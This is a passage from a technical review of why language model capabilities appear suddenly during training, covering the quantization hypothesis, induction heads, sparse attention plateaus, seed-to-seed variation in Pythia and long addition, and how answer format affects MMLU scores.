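The researchers built separate skills with known frequencies into the parity dataset, but they only assume that language has the same structure. A smooth loss curve cannot confirm this, because sudden steps with the right timing can add up to any steadily falling curve, as *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out. Other researchers have since adopted the assumptions. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses them to study how a network's design affects its scaling, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses them to study training on limited text, but neither use is independent evidence that quanta exist.

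A theoretical result has made one of the assumptions easier to accept. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) proves that a shallow network trained to imitate another network learns that network's components at separate times, and that the total loss follows a power law. Unlike in the two-weight model, the network has to discover the components itself. The proof still assumes that the components' strengths follow a power law.

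### Evidence from single tokens

The hypothesis implies that if predicting a token takes only one quantum, the loss on that token should drop once, at the scale where models acquire that quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, after inherited traits that depend on one gene. A polygenic prediction depends on several quanta, so its loss falls in several smaller steps and can look gradual.

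A whole benchmark's score should likewise jump if the benchmark depends on one quantum, or on several of similar frequency, and rise gradually if its quanta differ widely in frequency. On this theory, whether a benchmark requires one algorithm or many facts matters less than how much its quanta differ in frequency.

To look for single drops, they measured the loss on about 10 million tokens using Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. The loss on some tokens fell abruptly once as the models grew, but on most it improved at several sizes. If the hypothesis is right, most tokens must be polygenic, although an entirely gradual process would produce similar curves. The abrupt falls are also uncertain because there was only one training run per size, and the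 researchers acknowledge that repeated runs might average out to a smooth decline.

They also tried to find the quanta directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, they computed the gradient of the loss and grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that these tokens probably relied on the same parts of the network. Many groups made sense, including one of numbers that continued a counting sequence. Group sizes should follow the same power law as the frequencies of the quanta. From the way loss fell with model size, they expected a slope of −1.08, and they measured about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

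This agreement supports the theory only weakly. The slope is −(α + 1), so an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44. A tenfold larger model would remove 9% of the excess loss at the low end of that range and 64% at the high end.

A much larger study, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and took the curve's midpoint as the time the token was learned. In the examples they compared across three seeds, each token's loss fell at about the same point in every run. They then gave every token's drop the same average shape, keeping only the differences in timing. This reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve whether they varied training steps, amount of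 data or model size.

The result supports the idea that a smooth average hides localised improvements, but it doesn't establish that each improvement is a single skill. Fitting one S-curve per token assumes one main drop in loss, so a token whose loss fell in two stages would still get a single learning time.

Wang and colleagues also gave more weight in training to text whose tokens were due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the held-out loss fell 11% faster. In a second experiment, they chose text by fitting a smooth power law to the loss on each sample, and gained about 12%. Since the smooth fits worked as well, the benefit evidently comes from knowing when text is most useful and does not require sudden learning.

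### Breakthroughs within one token's loss

Polygenic tokens are a problem for any method that tracks only the total loss on each token, because several skills may be lowering it at once. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split that loss further. They break the movement of a network's parameters between two saved copies into perpendicular directions, and estimate how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each token. They then group tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

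The researchers tested the method on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, a task in which some digits need a carry from the column to the right. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. In the group with the most carries, only 51% of the tokens needed one. Grouping tokens by direction produced a group in which 97% did. About 36% of the groups based on direction also had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

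The researchers trained a second model, with 40 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens that fitted a simple grammatical description. One group was "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

These are the method's best results. The 97% is for a single group, and for each direction the researchers excluded nearly half of the addition tokens because movement along that direction had increased the loss on them. Tokens that improve together along one direction probably share a skill, but switching that direction off would be a stronger test. The method also requires frequent saved copies of the model and a lot of computation, and nobody has yet shown it working on a large model.

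### What decides which skill comes first

*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple exception to the quantization model, in which frequency alone determines when a network learns a skill. The researchers trained a two-layer network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, although the quantization model predicts ten times as long. Performance on the rare task began to improve quickly just as the network finished learning the common one, which the researchers call the Domino effect.

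Their explanation involves the optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into parameter changes. Under plain gradient descent, the network learns a rare skill slowly because the skill's gradient is small. Some optimisers use only the sign of each parameter's gradient and change every parameter by the same amount. The common skill then determines nearly all the signs until the network has mastered it. After that, the common skill's gradient vanishes and the network learns the rare skill in full-sized steps. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, behaves somewhere between these two types.

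This undermines one step in the derivation of the smooth curve. If each new skill took equally long, n would be proportional to the number of training steps, and the excess loss would fall with exponent α instead of α/(α+1) (for α = 0.4, 0.4 instead of 0.29). But in the researchers' simplified model, the Domino effect was clear only for the first few skills, and only when the frequencies fell off steeply.

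Skills may also depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model treats skills as independent and leaves out how one builds on another. Michaud and his co-authors had already listed this weakness in their model.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) extend the theory to skills that depend on one another in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. Using several approximations, they derive that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by the share of examples that need it. A skill's difficulty depends on what the network has already learned, so learning one skill can make another easier to learn.

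They first tested how frequency affects learning, using 64 separate two-bit parity tasks of equal difficulty. The network learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on a typical task. They then let some tasks build on others. When the simpler and more complex tasks were about equally common, the network learned the simpler ones first. When the complex tasks were five times as common, it learned most of them first, apparently without building on the simpler ones. The order of learning therefore depends on how often each task appears in the training data as well as on which tasks build on others.

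The evidence about difficulty is weaker. The researchers studied a transformer that learned to write numbers as English words, but they could estimate difficulty only from how many parts of the network an update involved. They have not applied the theory to ordinary text, and they acknowledge that complex skills may develop gradually.

Their most informative experiment on the shape of a jump used 32 tasks with two parts each, one private to the task and one shared by all. The answer was 0 if both parts were 1, and 1 otherwise. On the task they examined most closely, the loss first fell to about half a bit, stayed there, and dropped again when the network learned the shared part. A loss of half a bit is expected if the network knows only the private part. When that part is 0, the answer is certainly 1, and when it is 1, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which gives a loss of one bit.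 In plain parity, knowing only some of the bits doesn't help predict the answer, so the loss stays flat until the end. Whether a task with several parts improves in visible stages or all at once can therefore depend on whether any part is useful without the others.

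## Copying from context and the search for the right attention pattern

If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice and the word "Mrs" comes up again, "Dursley" is a good guess for the next word, even if the name never appeared in the training text. Transformers learn this kind of copying suddenly during training. The copying depends on two attention heads working together, and researchers understand both well enough to test what delays it.

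### How two heads copy a token

Take the string A B C A B. C followed B the first time, so C is a sensible guess for what comes next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of networks, uses this string to explain the induction circuit. A circuit is a set of network parts that together carry out one identifiable computation, and this one has two steps:

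1. In an early layer, a previous-token head reads from the token just before each position and adds a record of it there. The C in third place now carries the record "came after B".
2. In a later layer, an induction head compares the current token, B, with all these records. Only the C has a matching record, so the head reads from it and raises the probability that the next token is C.

The steps are the same whatever A, B and C stand for, so the circuit is a simple algorithm rather than a stored table of word pairs. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to run it, because the records must exist before another head can use them.

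The records help with copying only if the induction head uses them, and the induction head needs the records to find a match. Without them, its attention stays spread over the whole text, so in a passage of 500 tokens the right token gets about 1/500 of it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, therefore presume that neither head reduces the loss by itself. This slightly simplifies the case of ordinary text, where knowing the last two words is useful even without copying. For copying, though, the two heads resemble the two multiplied weights in the model of sparse parity. Improving either head helps only in proportion to how good the other already is, which should produce a plateau and then a jump.

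### When copying appears in language models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described this jump in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. At first the difference was less than 0.22 bits. It rose to about 0.58 bits between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there for the rest of training, with similar results across model sizes. Induction heads formed during the same period, and neither change occurred in models with only one layer.

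The models' new mistakes also fitted the explanation. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, they became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and her colleagues also changed the network's design so that each position automatically carried some information about the token before it, which the previous-token head normally provides. One-layer models then developed the ability, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small trained models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit from context.

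The evidence for larger models was much weaker. The researchers had only one training run per model, data from about 15 points in training for each large model, and no removal experiments at full scale. They acknowledged that other circuits combining heads from different layers might have formed during the same period and contributed to the effect.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that switched off the induction heads in three models while they predicted made-up token sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and fell sharply but stayed above chance in the one with 3 billion. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads explain copying well, but "in-context learning" also includes abilities such as following worked examples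 in a prompt, for which other heads may matter more.

The timing of this jump is surprisingly regular. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of sequences per training step, B, and the number of tokens per sequence, C. They found that induction heads begin to form after about

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

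training steps. With about 1,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens, roughly what the Pythia models saw at each step, the formula gives about 390 steps out of Pythia's 143,000. Adding model size did not improve the prediction for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and three seeds gave similar results.

The correlation between predicted and observed timing, measured in tokens, was 0.986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because the predicted and observed token counts (U·B·C) share the factor B·C, which varied enormously between runs. The similar timing across seeds and model sizes is better evidence that this jump is predictable.

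Whether induction heads form also depends on how often copying would correctly predict the next word in the training text. Using artificial text with controlled repetition, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads never formed when a repeated word was followed by the same word as before only 10% of the time, no matter how often the word recurred.

### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

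If the jump comes from parts that depend on each other, supplying some of them from the start should make learning smoother. Singh and colleagues tested this with a two-layer transformer. Each example showed two pictures with randomly chosen labels, then a third picture that matched one of the first two, and the network had to give that picture's label. Accuracy stayed at 50%, the result of guessing between the two labels shown, and then jumped to almost 100%.

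The researchers then held selected activity inside the network at its ideal value throughout training. When they gave the network a perfect previous-token attention pattern, the jump kept a similar shape. When they supplied everything the first layer had to compute, the jump still occurred but took about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000. The loss fell smoothly, or almost smoothly, only when the network had a single part left to learn, either copying the label to the output or matching the third picture to an earlier one.

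They concluded that three parts have to develop together: recording the previous token, matching it, and copying what the match points to. The development of each part depended on different features of the data. The matching developed more slowly when the data had more kinds of picture, and the copying did when it had more labels. One correct attention pattern is therefore not always enough to remove a plateau, even in a circuit this small.

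### Why narrow attention is slow to learn

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for the plateau. In sparse attention, a head reads from only a few of the available tokens. In the paper's simplest task, the network receives T random vectors of d numbers each, and the right answer is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. The network has to learn both the matrix and which vector to use.

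Let w measure how much of the matrix the network has learned, and let a be the relevant vector's advantage in attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and near the start they change at the rates

dw/dt = (1 + a)/(T√d) and da/dt = w/(T√d).

At first only w changes, and it changes slowly because the relevant vector receives just 1/T of the attention. Once w has grown, a starts to grow too, and this speeds up the growth of w. The plateau lasts about ½·T√d·ln(εT√d), where ε is the fraction by which the loss must fall for the plateau to count as over. Doubling the number of vectors, T, slightly more than doubles the length of the plateau. Simulations of this simplified network closely matched the predicted scaling. Full transformers also had longer plateaus on longer inputs, but the exponents differed.

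The researchers next gave transformers a list of token pairs followed by one token from a pair. The transformers had to name its partner, which takes an induction circuit. The length of the plateau grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made the plateau almost five times as long. The researchers suspect the exponent is so high because the network has to learn two sparse attention patterns jointly. Both patterns did form at the same time, in one jump.

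Repetition in the training data shortened the plateau. The ability appeared up to four times sooner when training examples showed the relevant pair several times, and up to twice as soon when a couple of tokens were made more common across the whole training set. The tests contained no such repetition, so familiarity with repeated material doesn't fully explain the gain. But too much repetition taught the network shortcuts that failed on the test, such as answering with the most frequent partner.

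Findings on the effect of text length appear to conflict. Zucchet and his colleagues and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer inputs delay the jump, whereas in the formula of Aoyama and colleagues longer sequences bring it forward. Part of the difference comes from whether training is measured in steps or tokens. With ordinary text, each doubling of sequence length reduces the number of steps needed but raises the number of tokens by about 30%. Longer sequences of ordinary text also contain more repeated word pairs, whereas artificial tasks can hold the number of repeated pairs constant.

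In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) examined a network's outputs and internal states while its loss was flat. They trained a transformer with one layer and one head to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, with sums wrapping round at 17. The correct first output was a copy of the first number. The network soon got that one right but filled most of the other positions with repeated numbers. Its internal states at different output positions came to point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means exactly the same direction).

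The share of attention on the relevant inputs rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and it was already rising noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly moved. This is another case of hidden progress, but here the researchers could test whether it mattered. When they multiplied attention to the relevant inputs by 10 from the start, the network learned sooner. When they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau lasted longer.

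They also retrained the network with some of its final parameters already in place. The network showed no significant plateau when they supplied the final attention pattern. The plateau remained when they supplied the final embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) or the final feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately after attention. Only the attention pattern sped up learning, which suggests that a large head start is not enough by itself.

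### Fifty runs of the Pythia models

Unlike these artificial tasks, ordinary language has no known right place for a model to look, so *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Vatsal Baherwani and four colleagues at New York University, compares saved checkpoints of real language models. It uses Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Zhao and colleagues had already shown that, at the same model size, some seeds can succeed where others fail. Baherwani and colleagues studied when each success arrived within a run.

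The main test was a string of numbers followed by the same string with its last number missing. A model passed if it gave the missing number a higher probability than any other token. The researchers looked for the first checkpoint that passed. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so they could time most successes to within about 500 steps.

Models of the same size acquired the ability at widely different training steps. At the smaller sizes some seeds never learned it, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In the 410-million run examined most closely, the probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose very quickly to about 0.6, so the jump was not a product of pass-or-fail scoring.

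To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that passed with the one just before it. An attention head's output can be written as S·V, where S is the attention pattern and V holds the information available from each token. They gave both checkpoints the same prompt, took S for one head from the later checkpoint, and put it into the earlier one without changing that head's V or any other parameters. They did this for every head, ranked the heads by how much each raised the probability of the right answer, and then replaced S in the top heads at the same time.

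Two heads had changed in ways that fit the induction circuit. One had begun to read from the previous token, and the other from the place in the first string that the answer should come from. Patching these two heads alone restored most of the increase, according to the researchers' own short account, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026). Patching more heads, up to 16, raised the probability further, so the ability was spread over several heads.

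Three other tests followed the same pattern: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name in a sentence about two people. In the last test, where the correct answer was "Mary", one head put much of its attention on "John" before the jump and most of it on "Mary" afterwards.

Each test used a single prompt, so "the ability" here means the ability to solve that prompt. Different prompts for the same copying task became solvable at different steps of the same run, so a test that averaged over many prompts could show a more gradual rise than any one of them. The prompts evidently rely on some of the same heads, though. In the 410-million-parameter models, the 16 most influential heads for one prompt overlapped with those for another about 4.7 times as much as chance would predict, but the ratio ranged from 1.4 to 7.6 between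 seeds.

The random timing also contrasts with the regular appearance of induction heads. Word pairs recur constantly in ordinary text, so every training step contains many examples of simple copying. Long repeated strings of numbers are probably much rarer, which may explain the difference. Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition sped up learning in their experiments, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it on Pythia.

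### Bit maps and longer inputs

Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks in which they knew the right attention pattern. In one, the network received S random bits and had to output S new bits, each the parity of a fixed selection of s input bits. The task therefore combines many sparse parity problems. With S = 16 and s = 3, a one-layer transformer learned the output bits separately, in a series of jumps. In the jump they examined, two heads switched from attending broadly to attending to the right input bits as the loss on one output bit fell sharply. The order and timing of the jumps changed with the random seed.

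With 8 input bits, the network could learn every version of the task. With 16, it struggled when each output depended on about half of the inputs. With 32, it learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps except in the simplest cases, where each output depended on one input or on all of them. The number of possible selections of inputs is largest when each output depends on half of them, with 12,870 selections for 16 bits and about 600 million for 32.

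The researchers then raised the attention scores for the correct input bits, and the plateau disappeared. The network had made almost no progress on a 16-bit version with s = 8 in 10,000 steps, but with this change it learned the task in fewer than 1,000. Evidently, the network could compute the parity easily once it attended to the right bits.

Their other task used rows of coloured cells. One of 256 lookup tables determined each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours, and the network had to infer the table from earlier rows. The required attention pattern is simple, but longer rows made the plateau much longer. At 512 cells, no network made progress in 10,000 steps. Longer rows also meant fewer examples per step, which might have contributed to the delay, but biasing attention towards the right cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every row length.

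In most settings, changing the number of lookup tables changed how much separate information the model had to learn but did not affect the plateau. So the initial wait in these settings depended on learning where to attend. The number of tables can still affect how long the whole task takes to learn.

The researchers liken training to a search over possible attention patterns, in which each head is another chance to find the right one. This would explain why larger models succeed earlier, and adding heads did improve learning in both tasks. On the bit maps, 128 heads worked well even at the smallest possible head size. But increasing a model's size in other ways did not always help, since adding layers made the bit maps harder to learn. The search is also not necessarily random. In Barak and colleagues' parity experiments, training gradually built up the right weights, and adding neurons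 soon stopped helping.

Baherwani and his colleagues acknowledge that all their language models had fewer than a billion parameters and that they tested only basic abilities. They also warn that the artificial tasks can be solved by attending to fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to find a different position in each text, and attention patterns that vary with the text may be learned differently.

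### Grammar in BERT

Attention patterns also form before a broader ability in BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT with three random seeds and tracked heads that link grammatically related words. For example, when BERT predicts "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head might read from "ugly" and another from "builds".

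In all three runs, this grammatical attention appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Scores rose soon afterwards on BLiMP, a test in which the model must assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. Both changes remained abrupt under continuous metrics, and they came at a consistent point in training, unlike copying in Pythia.

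To test whether grammar depended on the attention pattern, the researchers added a penalty to the loss whenever a head attended strongly to a grammatically related word. After 100,000 steps, the average BLiMP score was 0.67, compared with 0.74 in normal training, and it no longer rose sharply during training. Guessing gives 0.5, so the penalty removed a little under a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model could evidently judge many of the sentences in other ways.

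Rewarding the same attention left the BLiMP score at 0.74 and made the model much worse at predicting hidden words. Grammatical attention therefore contributes to the ability, but increasing it does not improve the ability further. The penalty is also imprecise, because a head may attend to a related word for reasons unrelated to grammar.

### What patching proves about cause

The patching experiment in Pythia tests whether an earlier checkpoint fails only because it attends to the wrong positions. When the later attention pattern makes that checkpoint give the right answer, the rest of it must already be able to use the pattern. This is better evidence that the right attention pattern was missing than a jump in attention that merely coincides with a jump in ability.

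This experiment does not show that the patched head was the part that changed. A head's attention pattern depends on what earlier layers have computed. In the induction circuit, for instance, the second head uses the first head's output to find its target, so transferring the second head's pattern also transfers the first head's effect on it. The change might equally have been in the embeddings or in an earlier layer. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which favours large effects.

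Patching also covers only the last stretch before the jump, usually 1,000 steps. Other parts of the network may have developed slowly during the plateau, with the attention pattern forming last. Patching the same pattern into much earlier checkpoints would help test this. If it worked there too, attention would have been the bottleneck for most of the plateau.

Chen and colleagues raise a more general objection to experiments on finished networks. A network may fail when it loses a structure even if it did not need that structure to learn. Patching avoids part of this problem because it adds something instead of removing it, but it still provides no direct evidence about learning. Interventions during training do, and the strongest are those of Gopalani and Hu. They showed that giving a network the right attention pattern removed the plateau, while giving it other finished parts did not,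 though they tested only small networks on artificial tasks. The closest equivalent for language models is the modified design of Olsson and colleagues, which built in the previous-token step and made copying appear sooner.

Together, these experiments make a good case that finding the right attention pattern limits how soon simple copying appears. They do not explain why one of two Pythia models that differ only in their random seed finds the pattern much later than the other.

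## Long addition trained from hundreds of random starts

Ten seeds per size, as in the Pythia experiments, are enough to show that luck matters but too few to measure how the chance of success changes with size. If the true success rate is 45%, the rate measured from ten runs will typically be off by 16 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 200 runs. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size to add long numbers, changing only the seed between runs of the same size.

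The training sums had up to 35 digits per number, and the test sums had 40. Each digit came with a label for its position, and the answer began with its last digit, as in written addition at school. The sum 34 + 28 = 62 became "a0 3 a1 4 + a0 2 a1 8 > a1 2 a0 6". The labels let a network find the right digits by matching labels, as an induction head matches tokens, and with the reversed order each new digit depends on only two digits and a carry. One series of networks had six layers with 1 to 12 attention heads each, and the other had 1 to 12 layers with eight heads each.

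### Why equally trained networks differ on longer sums

The labels and the reversed order come from earlier work, in which luck had already affected the results. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained ten networks on sums of up to 40 digits. All ten reached a training loss close to zero and added perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. On longer sums their accuracy varied widely, and the best run solved over 98% of 100-digit sums.

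The hard part of long addition seems to be finding the right digits to add. The addition itself is easy to learn because there are few combinations of two digits and a carry. But networks trained on ten-digit sums often added digits next to the right ones when given eleven-digit sums. Zhou and colleagues also combined three sets of starting weights with five orders of the training data. The data order changed the results even when the starting weights were the same, but some sets of starting weights gave good results with every order.

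This kind of split can arise when the training data fits two different rules. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both a correct rule (move the main auxiliary verb to the front) and a wrong one (move the first auxiliary verb). They then tested the networks on sentences where the rules disagree, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," which the wrong rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Networks score about 100% on such sentences if they have learned the correct rule and about 0% if they have learned the wrong one. For addition, the random split is well documented but only partly explained, because the researchers do not identify what the failing networks compute.

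### Scoring the shape of a curve

To compare the curves that different seeds produce, the researchers used two scores from BIG-Bench. Let y₁, y₂, … be the accuracies at successive model sizes, and let I be the highest accuracy minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest comes at a smaller size than the lowest. Then

linearity = I / (root mean square of the steps yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)

breakthroughness = I / (root median square of the same steps).

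Two imaginary curves show how the scores separate:

| Accuracy at six sizes | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.98, 0.99, 1 | 2.3 | 100 |

One huge step raises the mean of the squares but barely changes the median, so linearity falls and breakthroughness can be very high. Neither formula includes the sizes themselves, so a curve gets the same scores whether its steep step spans a doubling in size or a hundredfold increase.

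On both addition and a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, performance stayed flat and then jumped as network size increased for some seeds, and climbed steadily for others. The sharpest counting curve came from seed 93 and the straightest from seed 205. These were the extremes among 250 seeds, so they don't indicate how common either shape is. Using the same seed for networks of different sizes doesn't make their random starts related, so each curve is a set of unrelated draws, one per size.

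### A gradual change in the odds

At many sizes, the accuracies of the 200 addition runs were bimodal, with most runs in either a high or a low cluster. A curve drawn from one run per size therefore looks sudden when one run comes from the low cluster and the next from the high one, and smooth when successive runs come from the same cluster and that cluster shifts gradually.

Suppose a failed run scores 0, a successful run scores 1, and the chance of success rises from 30% to 45% to 60% over three sizes.

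| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Mean score over many runs | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Most common score | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mean rises by the same modest amount each time, while the most common result changes from total failure to total success. A researcher who trains one network per size has a 23% chance of seeing a jump at the large size only (0.7 × 0.55 × 0.6) and a 19% chance of seeing it at the medium size. The chance of a flat line, with all failures or all successes, is 23.5%. In the remaining 34.5% of cases, the score falls at some point even though larger networks have better odds of success.

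As the networks trained on long addition grew wider or deeper, their most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, but the mean rose more gradually. The share of runs with an accuracy above 20% also rose more gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs, except between two and three layers.

A larger network can also be less likely to learn a task but perform better when it does. In the counting task, widening four-layer networks first lowered the mean accuracy across all runs, then raised it. The mean among successful runs improved throughout, so the overall mean fell only because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

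### The smallest size that can succeed

One change in the distribution was abrupt. Models with two layers, or with only one head per layer, produced no cluster of successful runs. With three layers, or two heads per layer, some runs did very well, rather than all runs improving slightly. Zhao and colleagues interpret this point as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at a larger size, and a researcher with one run per size would usually place the jump there.

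So some thresholds remain despite random variation. The variation means that success becomes possible at one size and likely only at a larger one, and in these experiments only the first change was sharp. If none of 200 runs succeeds at some size, the true chance of success there is very probably below 1.5%.

"Minimum capacity" may still be too strong a term, because each addition network trained for at most 30,000 steps. A small network that needed ten times as many would look the same as one that could never learn addition. The counting task provides somewhat better evidence for a real limit. One-layer networks counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but every one of them failed on sequences twice as long. They had enough capacity to learn some way of counting, but apparently not one that works on longer sequences.

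### Two clusters under a continuous metric

Exact-match scoring could create clusters by itself. If six networks get 30%, 10%, 3%, 1%, 0.3% and 0.1% of digits wrong, and the errors are independent, their scores on 40-digit answers will be about 0, 0.01, 0.30, 0.67, 0.89 and 0.96. The error rates are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, but four of the six scores are close to 0 or 1.

To check for this, the researchers took the lowest probability in each answer that the network gave to a token it should have been certain of, and averaged these probabilities over the test problems. This metric is continuous and does not multiply the digits' probabilities together. The runs still often formed two clusters in both counting and addition.

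This makes it unlikely that pass-or-fail grading alone produced the split. But the score depends on the worst token in each answer, so a network with one unreliable position and 39 good ones would fall in the low cluster. Such a case is realistic, because Zhou and colleagues found that over 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had only one wrong digit, except in two runs with almost no correct answers. A network in the low cluster may therefore have learned most of the procedure.

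A network can also move between success and failure during training. Zhou and colleagues saw accuracy on longer sums fluctuate widely from one training step to the next. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports the same for reversed addition when other tasks in the training data supplied the longer examples. Some of the networks Zhao and colleagues counted as failures might have passed if training had stopped a little earlier or later.

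### Restarting a language model

Training a language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues reset parts of trained models and retrained them. They set the last attention layer and the output layer of Alibaba's 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to random values. They then trained the whole model on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, and repeated this with different random values. The first version of the study used 20 restarts for each mixture, and the final version used 80 for the smaller model.

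The test was MMLU, about 14,000 questions with four options each, on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. In the first version's results, the share of multiple-choice questions in the training data made a large difference to the 0.5-billion-parameter model:

- At 5%, most runs scored close to 0%.
- At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one still near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the score for guessing.
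- Above 20%, every run beat guessing.

The larger model, trained on the 10% mixture, beat guessing in every run.

A model that knew nothing but always named one of the four options would score about 25%, so the runs that scored near 0% were failing to answer in the required form. The clusters differed in whether the model had learned to give one of the permitted letters. Only the runs clearly above 25% had also learned to connect the letters to their knowledge of the subjects.

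The evidence for the larger model is less clear, because the two versions of the study describe it differently. The first, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, found no distinct clusters. As the share of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.01% to 0.5%, scores climbed gradually, because individual runs answered in the right form on only some questions. The final version reports clusters for this model too, in both accuracy and loss, from 20 restarts per mixture. Whether runs form clusters may therefore depend on which mixtures the researchers try.

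### Why the answer format matters so much

To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to pick an option and then find the letter attached to it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) found signs of these two stages inside language models, in that order.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested the second stage separately from knowledge by using a prompt that contains the answer. It states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. Every model they tested could write the colour itself with 100% accuracy, so any mistake with the letters had to come from the format. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's accuracy on the test rose from close to guessing to nearly 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. In the finished model, only a few attention heads per layer contributed noticeably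 to choosing the letter.

A similar gap appears between models of different sizes. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tested three versions of Chinchilla on choosing the letter beside a given random token. The version with 70 billion parameters did better than chance, but those with 1 and 7 billion did not. Three sizes so far apart give little evidence of how sudden the change was, but the results show that a small model can fail a multiple-choice test that requires no facts.

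A test's format can also hide knowledge that a model already has. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, identical except for their starting weights. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9% on MMLU when they had to choose a letter. They averaged 37.5% when the researchers left the options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. A model with 13 billion parameters, trained for longer, improved suddenly on the letter version at about 800 billion tokens and then did better with letters than with full texts. The probability of the correct answer also jumped, so pass-or-fail grading did not cause the sudden improvement.

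MMLU scores do not show the gradual improvement expected from a test of many separate facts. The questions draw on thousands of facts, but a model gets no credit for knowing them until it has learned one procedure that all the questions share. Its score can therefore stay at chance while it slowly learns the facts.

However, knowledge and format are not completely separate. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through the training of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and asked about each in six formats, such as completing a sentence, answering an open question or choosing a letter. If a model stores each fact once, a fact it can use in one format should become usable in every other format it has learned. In 47.9% of the testable cases, the model still could not use the fact in the other format by the expected point. Learning a format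 therefore makes only some of the model's knowledge usable at once.

### How well restarts stand in for full training

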